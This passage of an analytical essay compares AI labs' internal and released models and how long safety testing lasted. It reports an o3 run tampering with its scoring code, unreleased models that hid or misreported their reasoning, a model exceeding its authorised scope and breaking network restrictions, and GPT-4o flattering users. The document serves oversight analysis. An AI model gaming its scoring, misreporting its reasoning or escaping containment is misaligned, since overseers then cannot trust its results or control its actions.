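| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at the "low" setting, 53% at "medium" |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Training on ARC-AGI-1 | On 75% of the public training set | No direct training |
| Purpose | Demonstration | Chat and other products |

Unanswered puzzles explain only part of the lower score on ARC-AGI-1. At the medium setting, o3 returned no answer to seven of 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would still have been only 60%. At the high setting, o3 answered just 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but it tended to finish the easier ones first, so its score on the whole set would probably be much lower.

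The settings are not comparable, though, and the December scores were expensive to produce. By ARC Prize's figures, the four test runs would have cost about $1.3 million at o3-pro's later price. The high-compute run came to $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI could show that version in a broadcast, but few customers would have paid for it. The cheaper run still cost $26 per puzzle. Training on ARC-AGI puzzles may also have raised the scores, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

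The FrontierMath comparison has similar problems. Epoch AI published its result of about 10% on 18 April, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower score of 10% or less. The higher score may have depended on extra computing, tools or a vote among many attempts. If so, the released o3 may have been no worse than the December version under ordinary conditions.

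There is also some reason to discount the 25% score. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI held back. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but a score on problems it had never seen would be more convincing.

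Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. Part of the 117 days therefore went into turning an expensive demonstration into a product. A company that isn't trying to hide anything can still have an ability in its lab long before it can afford to offer it to millions of people.

o3 existed for at least 117 days before release if its two versions count as one model. If the April version counts separately, the firm minimum is only 15 days, the time METR spent evaluating earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training), according to OpenAI (2025). For measuring hidden capability, counting them as one model seems better, because customers had no general model at o3's level during those 117 days.

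Some customers could use part of o3's ability sooner. On 2 February 2025, 44 days after the announcement, OpenAI began offering deep research to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan. Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and it ran on a version of o3. OpenAI had released the smaller o3-mini two days earlier. It released o3's abilities in parts, and the 117-day wait was for the last and most general part.

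If we guess that OpenAI finished training o3 after the version of o1 whose results it published on 12 September 2024, its staff had o3 for at most 216 days, or about seven months, before its release.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 Orion internally. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September, that the results had disappointed the company, and that post-training was still under way. OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025. If staff could use it as soon as the first round ended, they had it for between 150 and 179 days before release. The wait was about as long for GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier.

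METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days, according to OpenAI (2025). If Bloomberg was right, the model had existed for more than twenty times as long. An evaluator's access dates therefore give a safe minimum for how long a model existed before release, but a very poor estimate of the actual time.

GPT-4.5 also shows that a long wait before release can hide very little capability. It scores 137.6 on the ECI, and the best public model at the end of September 2024 scored 136.6. Even if the first version of Orion had been as good as the final one, it would have been only a point ahead of what people could already use. The stronger o1 had been public for almost three months when GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI probably lost less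 by delaying it than by delaying a clear leader, so its wait is a poor guide to how long the company would hold back its best model.

The history of GPT-5 is less clear, partly because OpenAI changed what the name referred to. On 12 February 2025, Altman published a roadmap that put GPT-4.5 weeks away and GPT-5, which would include o3, months away. When he changed the plan on 4 April, OpenAI was still finding it harder than expected to combine everything.

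The complete system was thus presumably unfinished in early April, so at most 125 days passed between its completion and its release on 7 August. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them, so staff could have used a strong reasoning model well before the router worked. The date when the reasoning model was ready matters more for hidden capability, but Altman's statements do not reveal it.

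METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release, so the model existed for at least that long. METR had spent seven days with GPT-4.5 and 15 with o3. The increase could mean that OpenAI waited longer before each release, but it could equally mean that the wait stayed the same and OpenAI gave METR access earlier.

### Google's experimental releases

Google released both Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 in stages. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024 and made the model generally available on 5 February 2025. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made the model generally available on 17 June. Anyone could use the experimental versions, so they count as releases here.

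Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that Google used such releases to get feedback and improve a model before its full launch. The improvements were small, at least on the ECI. Epoch AI scores the December version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.2 and the February version at 135.8. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.2 points higher than the March version. The public therefore had a model nearly as capable as the finished one 56 days early for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 84 days early for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

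A company that adopts experimental releases can shorten the wait before release by two or three months without training or testing anything faster. Google offered developers a model under the provisional name Gemini-Exp-1206 on 6 December 2024, two months before the related Gemini 2.0 Pro. OpenAI followed the same practice with o1-preview and with GPT-4.5, which it called a research preview. The wait before these previews was shorter than the wait before GPT-4's launch partly because the companies now release at an earlier stage of the work.

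Knowledge cutoffs are the best evidence of how long Google had these models before their experimental releases. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it had the model for at most 83 days before release. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's documentation lists June or August 2024, depending on the service, so the maximum is 193 or 132 days.

These figures are loose upper limits, because training continues after the data cutoff. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021, eighteen months before its release, but it finished training only about seven months before release. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wait was therefore probably much shorter than 83 days. However, a company can add recent data to a model that its staff already use. The cutoff then dates only the latest version, and a version of similar ability could have existed before it.

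The minimum time a model existed before release is harder to find for Google's models. On the day Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, it already ranked first on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Enough people had to vote before the launch to rank it, which implies that the model existed at least a few days earlier.

### Limits for each model

The table includes GPT-5.2 because its knowledge cutoff gives a useful maximum for a later OpenAI model.

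| Model | Shortest possible wait | Longest plausible wait | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 195 days | 225 days | Good: OpenAI gave the month when training ended |
| o1-preview | 16 days | 255 days | Weak: press reports with unnamed sources |
| o1, full version | 84 days | 339 days | Good for the minimum, which rests on published results; weak for the maximum |
| o3 | 117 days, or 15 if the April version counts separately | 216 days | Good for the minimum; the maximum assumes that o3 came after o1 |
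| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | 179 days | Good for the minimum; the maximum rests on one press report |
| GPT-5 | About 28 days | 125 days | Fair for the minimum; the maximum is an inference from Altman's statements |
| GPT-5.2 | Several weeks | 102 days | Fair: customer tests and a knowledge cutoff |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Unknown | 193 days | Weak: knowledge cutoff only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few days | 83 days | Fair: knowledge cutoff |

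OpenAI's wait before release seems to have become shorter since GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public at least 195 days after training ended, and GPT-5.2 at most 102 days after its training data cutoff. Because training ends after the data cutoff, this comparison if anything understates the change. However, an earlier version of GPT-5.2 with older data might have been nearly as capable, which would make the real difference smaller. The wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also much shorter than for GPT-4, but it comes from another company, and there is no equally good figure for an older Gemini model.

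That is a difference between two points in time, and the models in between do not show a steady decline. If the April version of o3 counts as a separate model, a constant wait of between 84 and 102 days would fit every OpenAI model in the table after GPT-4. If both versions of o3 are one model, OpenAI's wait must have shortened by at least 15 days between o3 and GPT-5.2, but it could also have lengthened between o1 and o3. Most of the ranges are wide enough to fit a rising, falling or flat trend.

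Competition may have shortened the wait before release, as Shlegeris argues, but the dates do not show when the wait got shorter. If the whole drop came before o1, the crowded market of 2025 did little to cause it. The cause could then be new training methods, or a decision after GPT-4 to release models at an earlier stage.

OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by disclosing when staff outside the team that trained o1 first used a version better than GPT-4o. If that was in early 2024, the wait before o1-preview's release was about as long as GPT-4's seven months, and the shortening came later. If it was in August, OpenAI had already cut the wait to a few weeks at a time when most of its rivals had no reasoning model. The same date for GPT-5's reasoning model would show whether the wait changed again in 2025.

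A single date would not be enough for o3, because OpenAI changed the model between announcing it in December and releasing it 117 days later. OpenAI would also have to disclose when it finalized the released version, and how that version and the December one scored on the same problems with the same amount of computing. Outsiders could then tell how much of the 117 days OpenAI needed to make o3 affordable, and how much of that time customers went without an ability that OpenAI could already have sold them.

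## Whether companies release their best models

The dates in the previous section cover only models that companies eventually released. A company could release each product within weeks of finishing it and still keep its strongest model for its own staff. Until 2026, outsiders had only leaks, demonstrations and executives' remarks to judge whether companies were doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of its internal-only models with the ones it sold, and in August it disclosed an internal model that was somewhat better than anything it had released.

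### Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth

In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model in the same family as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later that year, but it never did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported in December that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to write training data and grade answers for the improved Sonnet of October 2024. Anthropic supposedly held Opus back because of its cost. Large models are expensive to run, so a smaller model is the better product if it can be trained to do most of the same things.

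SemiAnalysis published no test results, and Amodei contradicted its claim a month later. He wrote, in the same essay that gave the date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training, that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training it. He did not say whether he meant the June version, the October version or both, and SemiAnalysis's claim was about the October version. Bloomberg had reported in November 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus did better in tests than the previous Opus, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. Claude 3.5 Opus therefore probably existed, but the claim about training data rests on one firm's report, which Amodei denied fairly explicitly.

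Claude 3.5 Opus may not have been ahead of the public frontier for long. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 8.4 ECI points above the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus would have needed a larger lead over Sonnet than that to count as hidden capability at the end of the year.

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while the model was still in training, and said it had used Behemoth to teach the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but it left OpenAI's reasoning models out of the comparison. Meta reported that Behemoth scored 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, below the 78.0% that OpenAI had reported for o1 seven months earlier. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

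Behemoth was probably Meta's best model, and Meta did not release it. But customers could already get something better from OpenAI or Google. Behemoth is also a confirmed case of a company using a large unreleased model to train smaller ones, which makes SemiAnalysis's account of Anthropic plausible but does not prove it.

### The olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI's researchers said the company would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI released GPT-5 nineteen days after the announcement.

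This is the strongest case of hidden capability from 2025, because OpenAI said that its next product would not be its best model in mathematics. That model also had a large lead over public ones. MathArena, which tests models on new competition problems, gave the same exam to the models that were public at the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points.

Some of that difference came from how people used the public models. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, and reported that it solved five of the six problems, at first with short hints on two of them. If so, a public model could already reach the gold-medal score, but only for someone who knew how to use it this way and could pay for many attempts. In that case, OpenAI's lead was partly that its model could produce such proofs without outside help.

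The lead did not last long. In November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the weights of a mathematics model that it said had also solved five of the six problems. In programming, the experimental model was barely ahead of GPT-5 by September. OpenAI tried both on the twelve problems from the world finals of a university programming contest. GPT-5 solved eleven, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest one.

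### Internal models at the level of Gemini 3

In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Mark Chen told the journalist Ashlee Vance on a podcast that OpenAI had internal models that performed at the level of Gemini 3, which it expected to release soon. Executives often make such claims when a rival takes the lead, and outsiders can rarely check them. They could check this one after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It scores 153.3 on the ECI, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1.

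Chen's claim was therefore accurate, at least if he meant GPT-5.2. A company's best internal model can also be further ahead of its own released models than of the best model the public can use. OpenAI's best internal model scored about three points higher on the index than GPT-5, which its customers had. But anyone could use Gemini 3 Pro, so the public had access to almost the same capability as OpenAI's staff, as far as the index can measure.

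Chen also said even better models would follow. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but his remark does not show whether a version of it already existed in December.

In these cases from 2024 and 2025, no company spent a long time withholding a model that was clearly better overall than every public one. The olympiad model was well ahead in one subject for about four months. The version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 was further ahead overall, but OpenAI announced it immediately and later released a cheaper version. But companies have little reason to mention the models they keep secret, so these cases could be a poor sample.

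### Anthropic's February inventory

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses the risk from all of the company's models. One category in its appendix covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, for research or for narrow purposes such as producing training data. Anthropic wrote that their capabilities vary, "but none currently have capabilities beyond that of Claude Opus 4.6", which it had released on 5 February.

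Anthropic's statement is direct evidence for the view that companies hold little back. It appeared in a formal document about catastrophic risk, where an understatement would be embarrassing if it came out. The argument about Claude 3.5 Opus did not distinguish between using unreleased models to produce training data and holding back better models. Anthropic did use unreleased models to produce training data, but says they were no better than its product.

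The appendix covers only models that Anthropic "serves", inside or outside the company, so it might omit a stronger model that was still in training and not yet available to staff. The word "currently" also limits the statement to the time it was written. According to Delaney and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic at least six weeks before its announcement on 7 April, or by 24 February. The inventory was therefore out of date within weeks of Opus 4.6's release, and perhaps within days of its own publication.

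Anthropic deploys its frontier models internally first, so a report published in January might have had to list Opus 4.6 as an internal model better than any model on sale.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model to date, with "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model but did not offer it to the public. According to a separate Anthropic risk assessment, the company's own staff used the model heavily.

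By late May, Anthropic had changed its plans. On the 28th it announced that all customers would get models with Mythos-level cybersecurity abilities within weeks, because it had made quick progress on safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). On 9 June it released one new model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against dangerous uses, and trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had trained.

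The public therefore waited at least 105 days for a model of this class after Anthropic's staff first had one. The selected organisations had it for the last 63 of those days. After the release, the public and the partners use the same underlying model, but the safeguards in Fable 5 mean they do not have the same abilities in cybersecurity. Capabilities can therefore stay hidden after a release in subjects that the safeguards block.

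Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 on the ECI and Fable 5 scores 162.5, a difference about as large as the one between GPT-4o and o1-preview. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5, Anthropic's staff had a model some 7.5 points better than the one available to its ordinary customers in early April. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro later that month, and it scores within a point of Fable 5, so a rival closed most of the gap in general ability about six weeks before Anthropic did. This comparison does not cover cybersecurity, which was the reason for the restriction.

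### Model 2

The second disclosure came on 14 August, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month. It covers the situation as of 15 July and describes two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely. Anthropic considers Model 2 stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others, but "overall slightly more capable", as quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay about the report.

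Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 outside the company, though its staff use it heavily for coding, long tasks with tools and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic found the model a noticeable improvement for much of this work, but a smaller one than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, a lead he equates with about a month of progress. He also gives a measurement from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

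| Model | Who can use it | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff and selected organisations | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Staff and trusted partners; the public has Fable 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | Staff only | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could replace its research staff | – | 85% |

Model 2 scores 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, which is more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%. That looks like much more than a month of progress. But Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, even though the selection of problems put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, so CoBench scores do not depend only on general ability. Model 2 may be unusually good at the work Anthropic wants from it and only slightly better at everything else. thezvi similarly suspects that Anthropic did not bother to give a model meant for internal work the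 usual range of general skills.

The 1.5 points could also be too low because the tests have become too easy. If both models solve nearly every task, their scores can't show how much better one of them is. Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture improvements in its models, and that this made it less confident in its assessment than before.

Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models" that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. This is plausible, since researchers have to try out methods before using them in a product. But it does more to explain why Anthropic made the model than why it won't sell it. Heavy daily use suggests that the model is also good enough for many customers' programming work. thezvi mentions two other possible reasons, neither of which Anthropic has confirmed: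 that Model 2 is too dangerous to release, and that it would help other companies speed up their research. The second was the most common reason for secrecy in Field and colleagues' interviews.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls both models successors to Mythos 5, but Anthropic's own description does not support the implication that they were next in line for release. The next versions were Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September. Anthropic wrote that these had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released and met or exceeded Mythos 5's performance. The phrase "any model we have released" does not rule out a stronger unreleased model.

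With these dates, it is possible to follow Anthropic's internal lead over its own customers through half a year:

| Date in 2026 | Best Anthropic model in internal use | Best Anthropic model open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February, at the latest | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
| 28 May | Mythos Preview or a later version | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, the same model with safeguards |
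| 15 July | Model 2 | Fable 5 |

Anthropic's staff had a clearly better model than its public customers for at least 105 of the 160 days between 5 February and 15 July, or about two-thirds of the time. This count assumes that nothing stronger was used internally on the days in the first and fourth rows.

### OpenAI's withheld models and the November reports

OpenAI also became slower to release its best models in 2026. Axios reports that the company delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI began the rollout in September with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, much as Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did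 not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An internal research model also broke through its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company disclosed these dates on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Shelving a finished model widens the gap between internal and public models, but a pause in training does not by itself, because it slows progress on both.

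*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. The article reports that the models were hard to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. It also reports that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. unwire.hk points out that neither company has formally decided to stop releasing models.

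Two dozen sources are a lot, but they are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. "Far more powerful" is also not a measurement. In July, Anthropic's best internal model was only slightly better than its best released one. Either the company made a large advance in the next four months, or the sources meant abilities that its index measures poorly.

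Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of a Claude model that the public cannot use. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs. If other mathematicians confirm these results, the proofs would be much better evidence of a large lead than the sources' description. Like the 2025 olympiad result, they would still show a lead in only one subject, and only if the public models could not have done the same with as much effort.

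In their replies, the companies did not dispute that they have stronger models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Some of the people Mills spoke to favour a middle course, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders use them only through products for particular fields, such as science. Customers would then benefit from these models but could not test them directly.

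### What outsiders can now see

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer's main public duty is to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. A model kept inside the company does not require a report. The developer must also publish a general framework that covers risks from internal use, but the law exempts the developer's quarterly summaries to the state from public-records requests. The state may therefore know about a model like Model 2 before the public does, if the developer chooses to describe it in a summary.

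Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its Risk Reports go beyond what the law requires it to publish. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has criticised the compliance document for containing no binding provisions on internal deployment. The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

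Voluntary reports can also arrive late. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each can describe the situation as it stood up to a month before publication. A model that entered internal use on 16 July, the day after the August report's coverage date, might not appear in a report until the following February, after seven months of internal use. The wait for GPT-4's release was equally long. Anthropic can publish an additional assessment sooner, as it did for Mythos Preview, but that model was about to go to outside organisations.

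The reports do describe internal use, which release dates cannot show. Anthropic now reviews a model before staff use it widely, and it first gave Model 2 to a limited group in parts of the company with better controls. thezvi notes that this review is much shorter than the one before a public release, consists mostly of discussions among senior staff, and relies largely on tests of earlier versions. In 2025, METR asked companies to test models before widespread internal use, and Anthropic's review is a modest step in that direction.

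METR, an outside reviewer, examined one part of the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but said that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys of how staff use the models. These surveys would also help measure hidden capability, because staff who use both Model 2 and Mythos 5 every day know how much the models differ in practice.

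Anthropic's plans to sell shares have created another source of information about its models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the company's 26 October filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which Anthropic says that its models write a growing share of its code and that its monitoring does not cover every internal deployment. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. But the company only has to describe risks to investors, and it need not compare its unreleased models with public ones.

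### A change in practice or in disclosure

Timing partly explains the apparent reversal between Anthropic's two Risk Reports. In February the company had nothing better than its product, and in July it had something better that it did not intend to sell. The February report came out within weeks of the release of Opus 4.6, when a company's internal lead is usually smallest. A report from early April would have shown a larger lead than the August one did. The two reports therefore cannot establish a trend, and Anthropic's lead probably rose and fell in the same way between its releases in 2025, when it published nothing comparable.

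Exploratory models that never become products are probably not new either. Anthropic describes them as part of its standard process, OpenAI had one at the olympiad, and xAI had dozens of internal models in July 2025. In this respect, the public mainly learned in 2026 what companies were already doing. It is less clear whether such models were often better than the public ones. Anthropic's statement in February suggests that its own were not at that time.

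Companies held back finished, general models because of what the models could do, which does look new. In 2024 and 2025, the known reasons for holding models back were cost, disappointing performance or unfinished work. Mythos Preview was finished enough for paying organisations to use, and OpenAI had already scheduled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The motive has precedents, since OpenAI delayed GPT-2 and GPT-4 partly for safety reasons, but OpenAI had far fewer close rivals then.

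Mythos Preview is also a difficult case for the argument from competition. OpenAI had the best public model on 7 April, so Anthropic did not have the large lead that usually explains why a company would wait. It could probably have taken the lead by releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. If rivals catch up after 104 days on average, the formula used earlier implies that Anthropic lost about 45% of its expected time in the lead by waiting 63 days until Fable 5. Anthropic earned something from the selected organisations in the meantime, and it may have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, but close competition did not force it to release its best model as soon as it had one.

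## What shorter testing leaves unknown

A company that cuts its testing can release a model sooner, so less capability stays hidden from customers. But it may also be selling a model with abilities that nobody, including its own staff, has discovered. The risk is small if testers find nearly everything important in the first few days, and much larger if some abilities take months to find.

### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

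On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had been given six months with GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some now had less than a week.

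Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays one source's statement that testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work. If this is accurate, finding those capabilities took far longer than the whole test period that some testers later got.

Sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models, meaning train them further on specialised data, to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints instead of the finished model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

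OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning tests.

OpenAI's system card for o3 partly supports this reply. OpenAI tested o3 throughout training, gave outside assessors the launch candidates as well as earlier checkpoints, and trained versions that do not refuse dangerous requests. But its last round of tests on the launch candidates was automated. OpenAI also describes the results in the card as a lower bound, because further fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools could bring out more ability.

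Comparing six months for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 probably exaggerates how much testing time shrank. OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's six months making the model safer, and from December 2024 it let outside researchers apply to test an early version of o3. But the version released to customers was different, and testers may well have had only days with it.

A simple model shows how much the time could matter. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular ability every day, and need 60 days on average. The probability of missing it after *t* days is then exp(−*t*/60):

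| Days of testing | Chance of missing the ability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 89% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 28 | 63% |
| 180 | 5% |

The 60-day figure comes from one anonymous recollection about GPT-4, so the percentages are only illustrative. Automation also changes these percentages. For 15 days of testing to be as thorough as 180, testers would have to work twelve times as fast. Automation could plausibly make that possible for a fixed set of questions that a computer can ask and grade, but it helps much less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

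### How much time outside evaluators get

METR's access to OpenAI's models grew during 2025, from seven days with GPT-4.5 to about four weeks with GPT-5. Anthropic gave outside evaluators one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). These figures do not show a general decline in testing time, but they exclude testing by the companies' own staff.

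According to the same paper, evaluators with brief access can try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and reach more certain conclusions. The company then has to supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay the release.

In 15 days, METR found that o3 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. These were longer tasks than it had expected from earlier trends. In 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, o3 tampered with the code that measured its score. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding abilities, but warned that the model's outputs might not reveal this. Detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning.

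OpenAI gave several outside organisations that kind of access to GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Cybersecurity and biology testers also got versions without the usual safeguards. A day of testing can therefore reveal more about one model than about another, so the number of days is only a rough measure of how thorough the tests were.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers decide how much access to give, and that most evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and get its approval before publishing. It says it reviews their reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. Published reports may still leave out some of what evaluators found.

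### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had completed its pre-release tests and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was six pages long and contained few safety results. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called it "meager". He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them but decided to withhold the results until every Gemini user had the model. Google's statement of 2 April fits the second explanation, as does the card's promise of a detailed technical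 report once the 2.5 series is generally available.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at an international summit in 2024. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The late model card is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor testing. But for three weeks, people could use the model without any way to check whether the testing was poor or just the disclosure.

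### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions: OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

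Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause. Kahn and Nolan describe it as allowing OpenAI to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor already had a similar one. OpenAI's wording is narrower, and outsiders would at least know from the public announcement when the company used the exception.

The clause concerns protection against known dangers and does not shorten the search for unknown ones. But it depends on good testing, because OpenAI cannot judge the effect of weaker safeguards without knowing what its model can do. In the same revision, OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models, and that experts would still do detailed studies to check that these tests measured the right things.

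### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released an update that flattered users. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It released the update because the users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong. The flattery probably came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people can prefer answers that agree with them.

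Wide use exposed the model's flattery within days, but this is little evidence that testing was too short, because another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, or more willingness to act on its experts' doubts.

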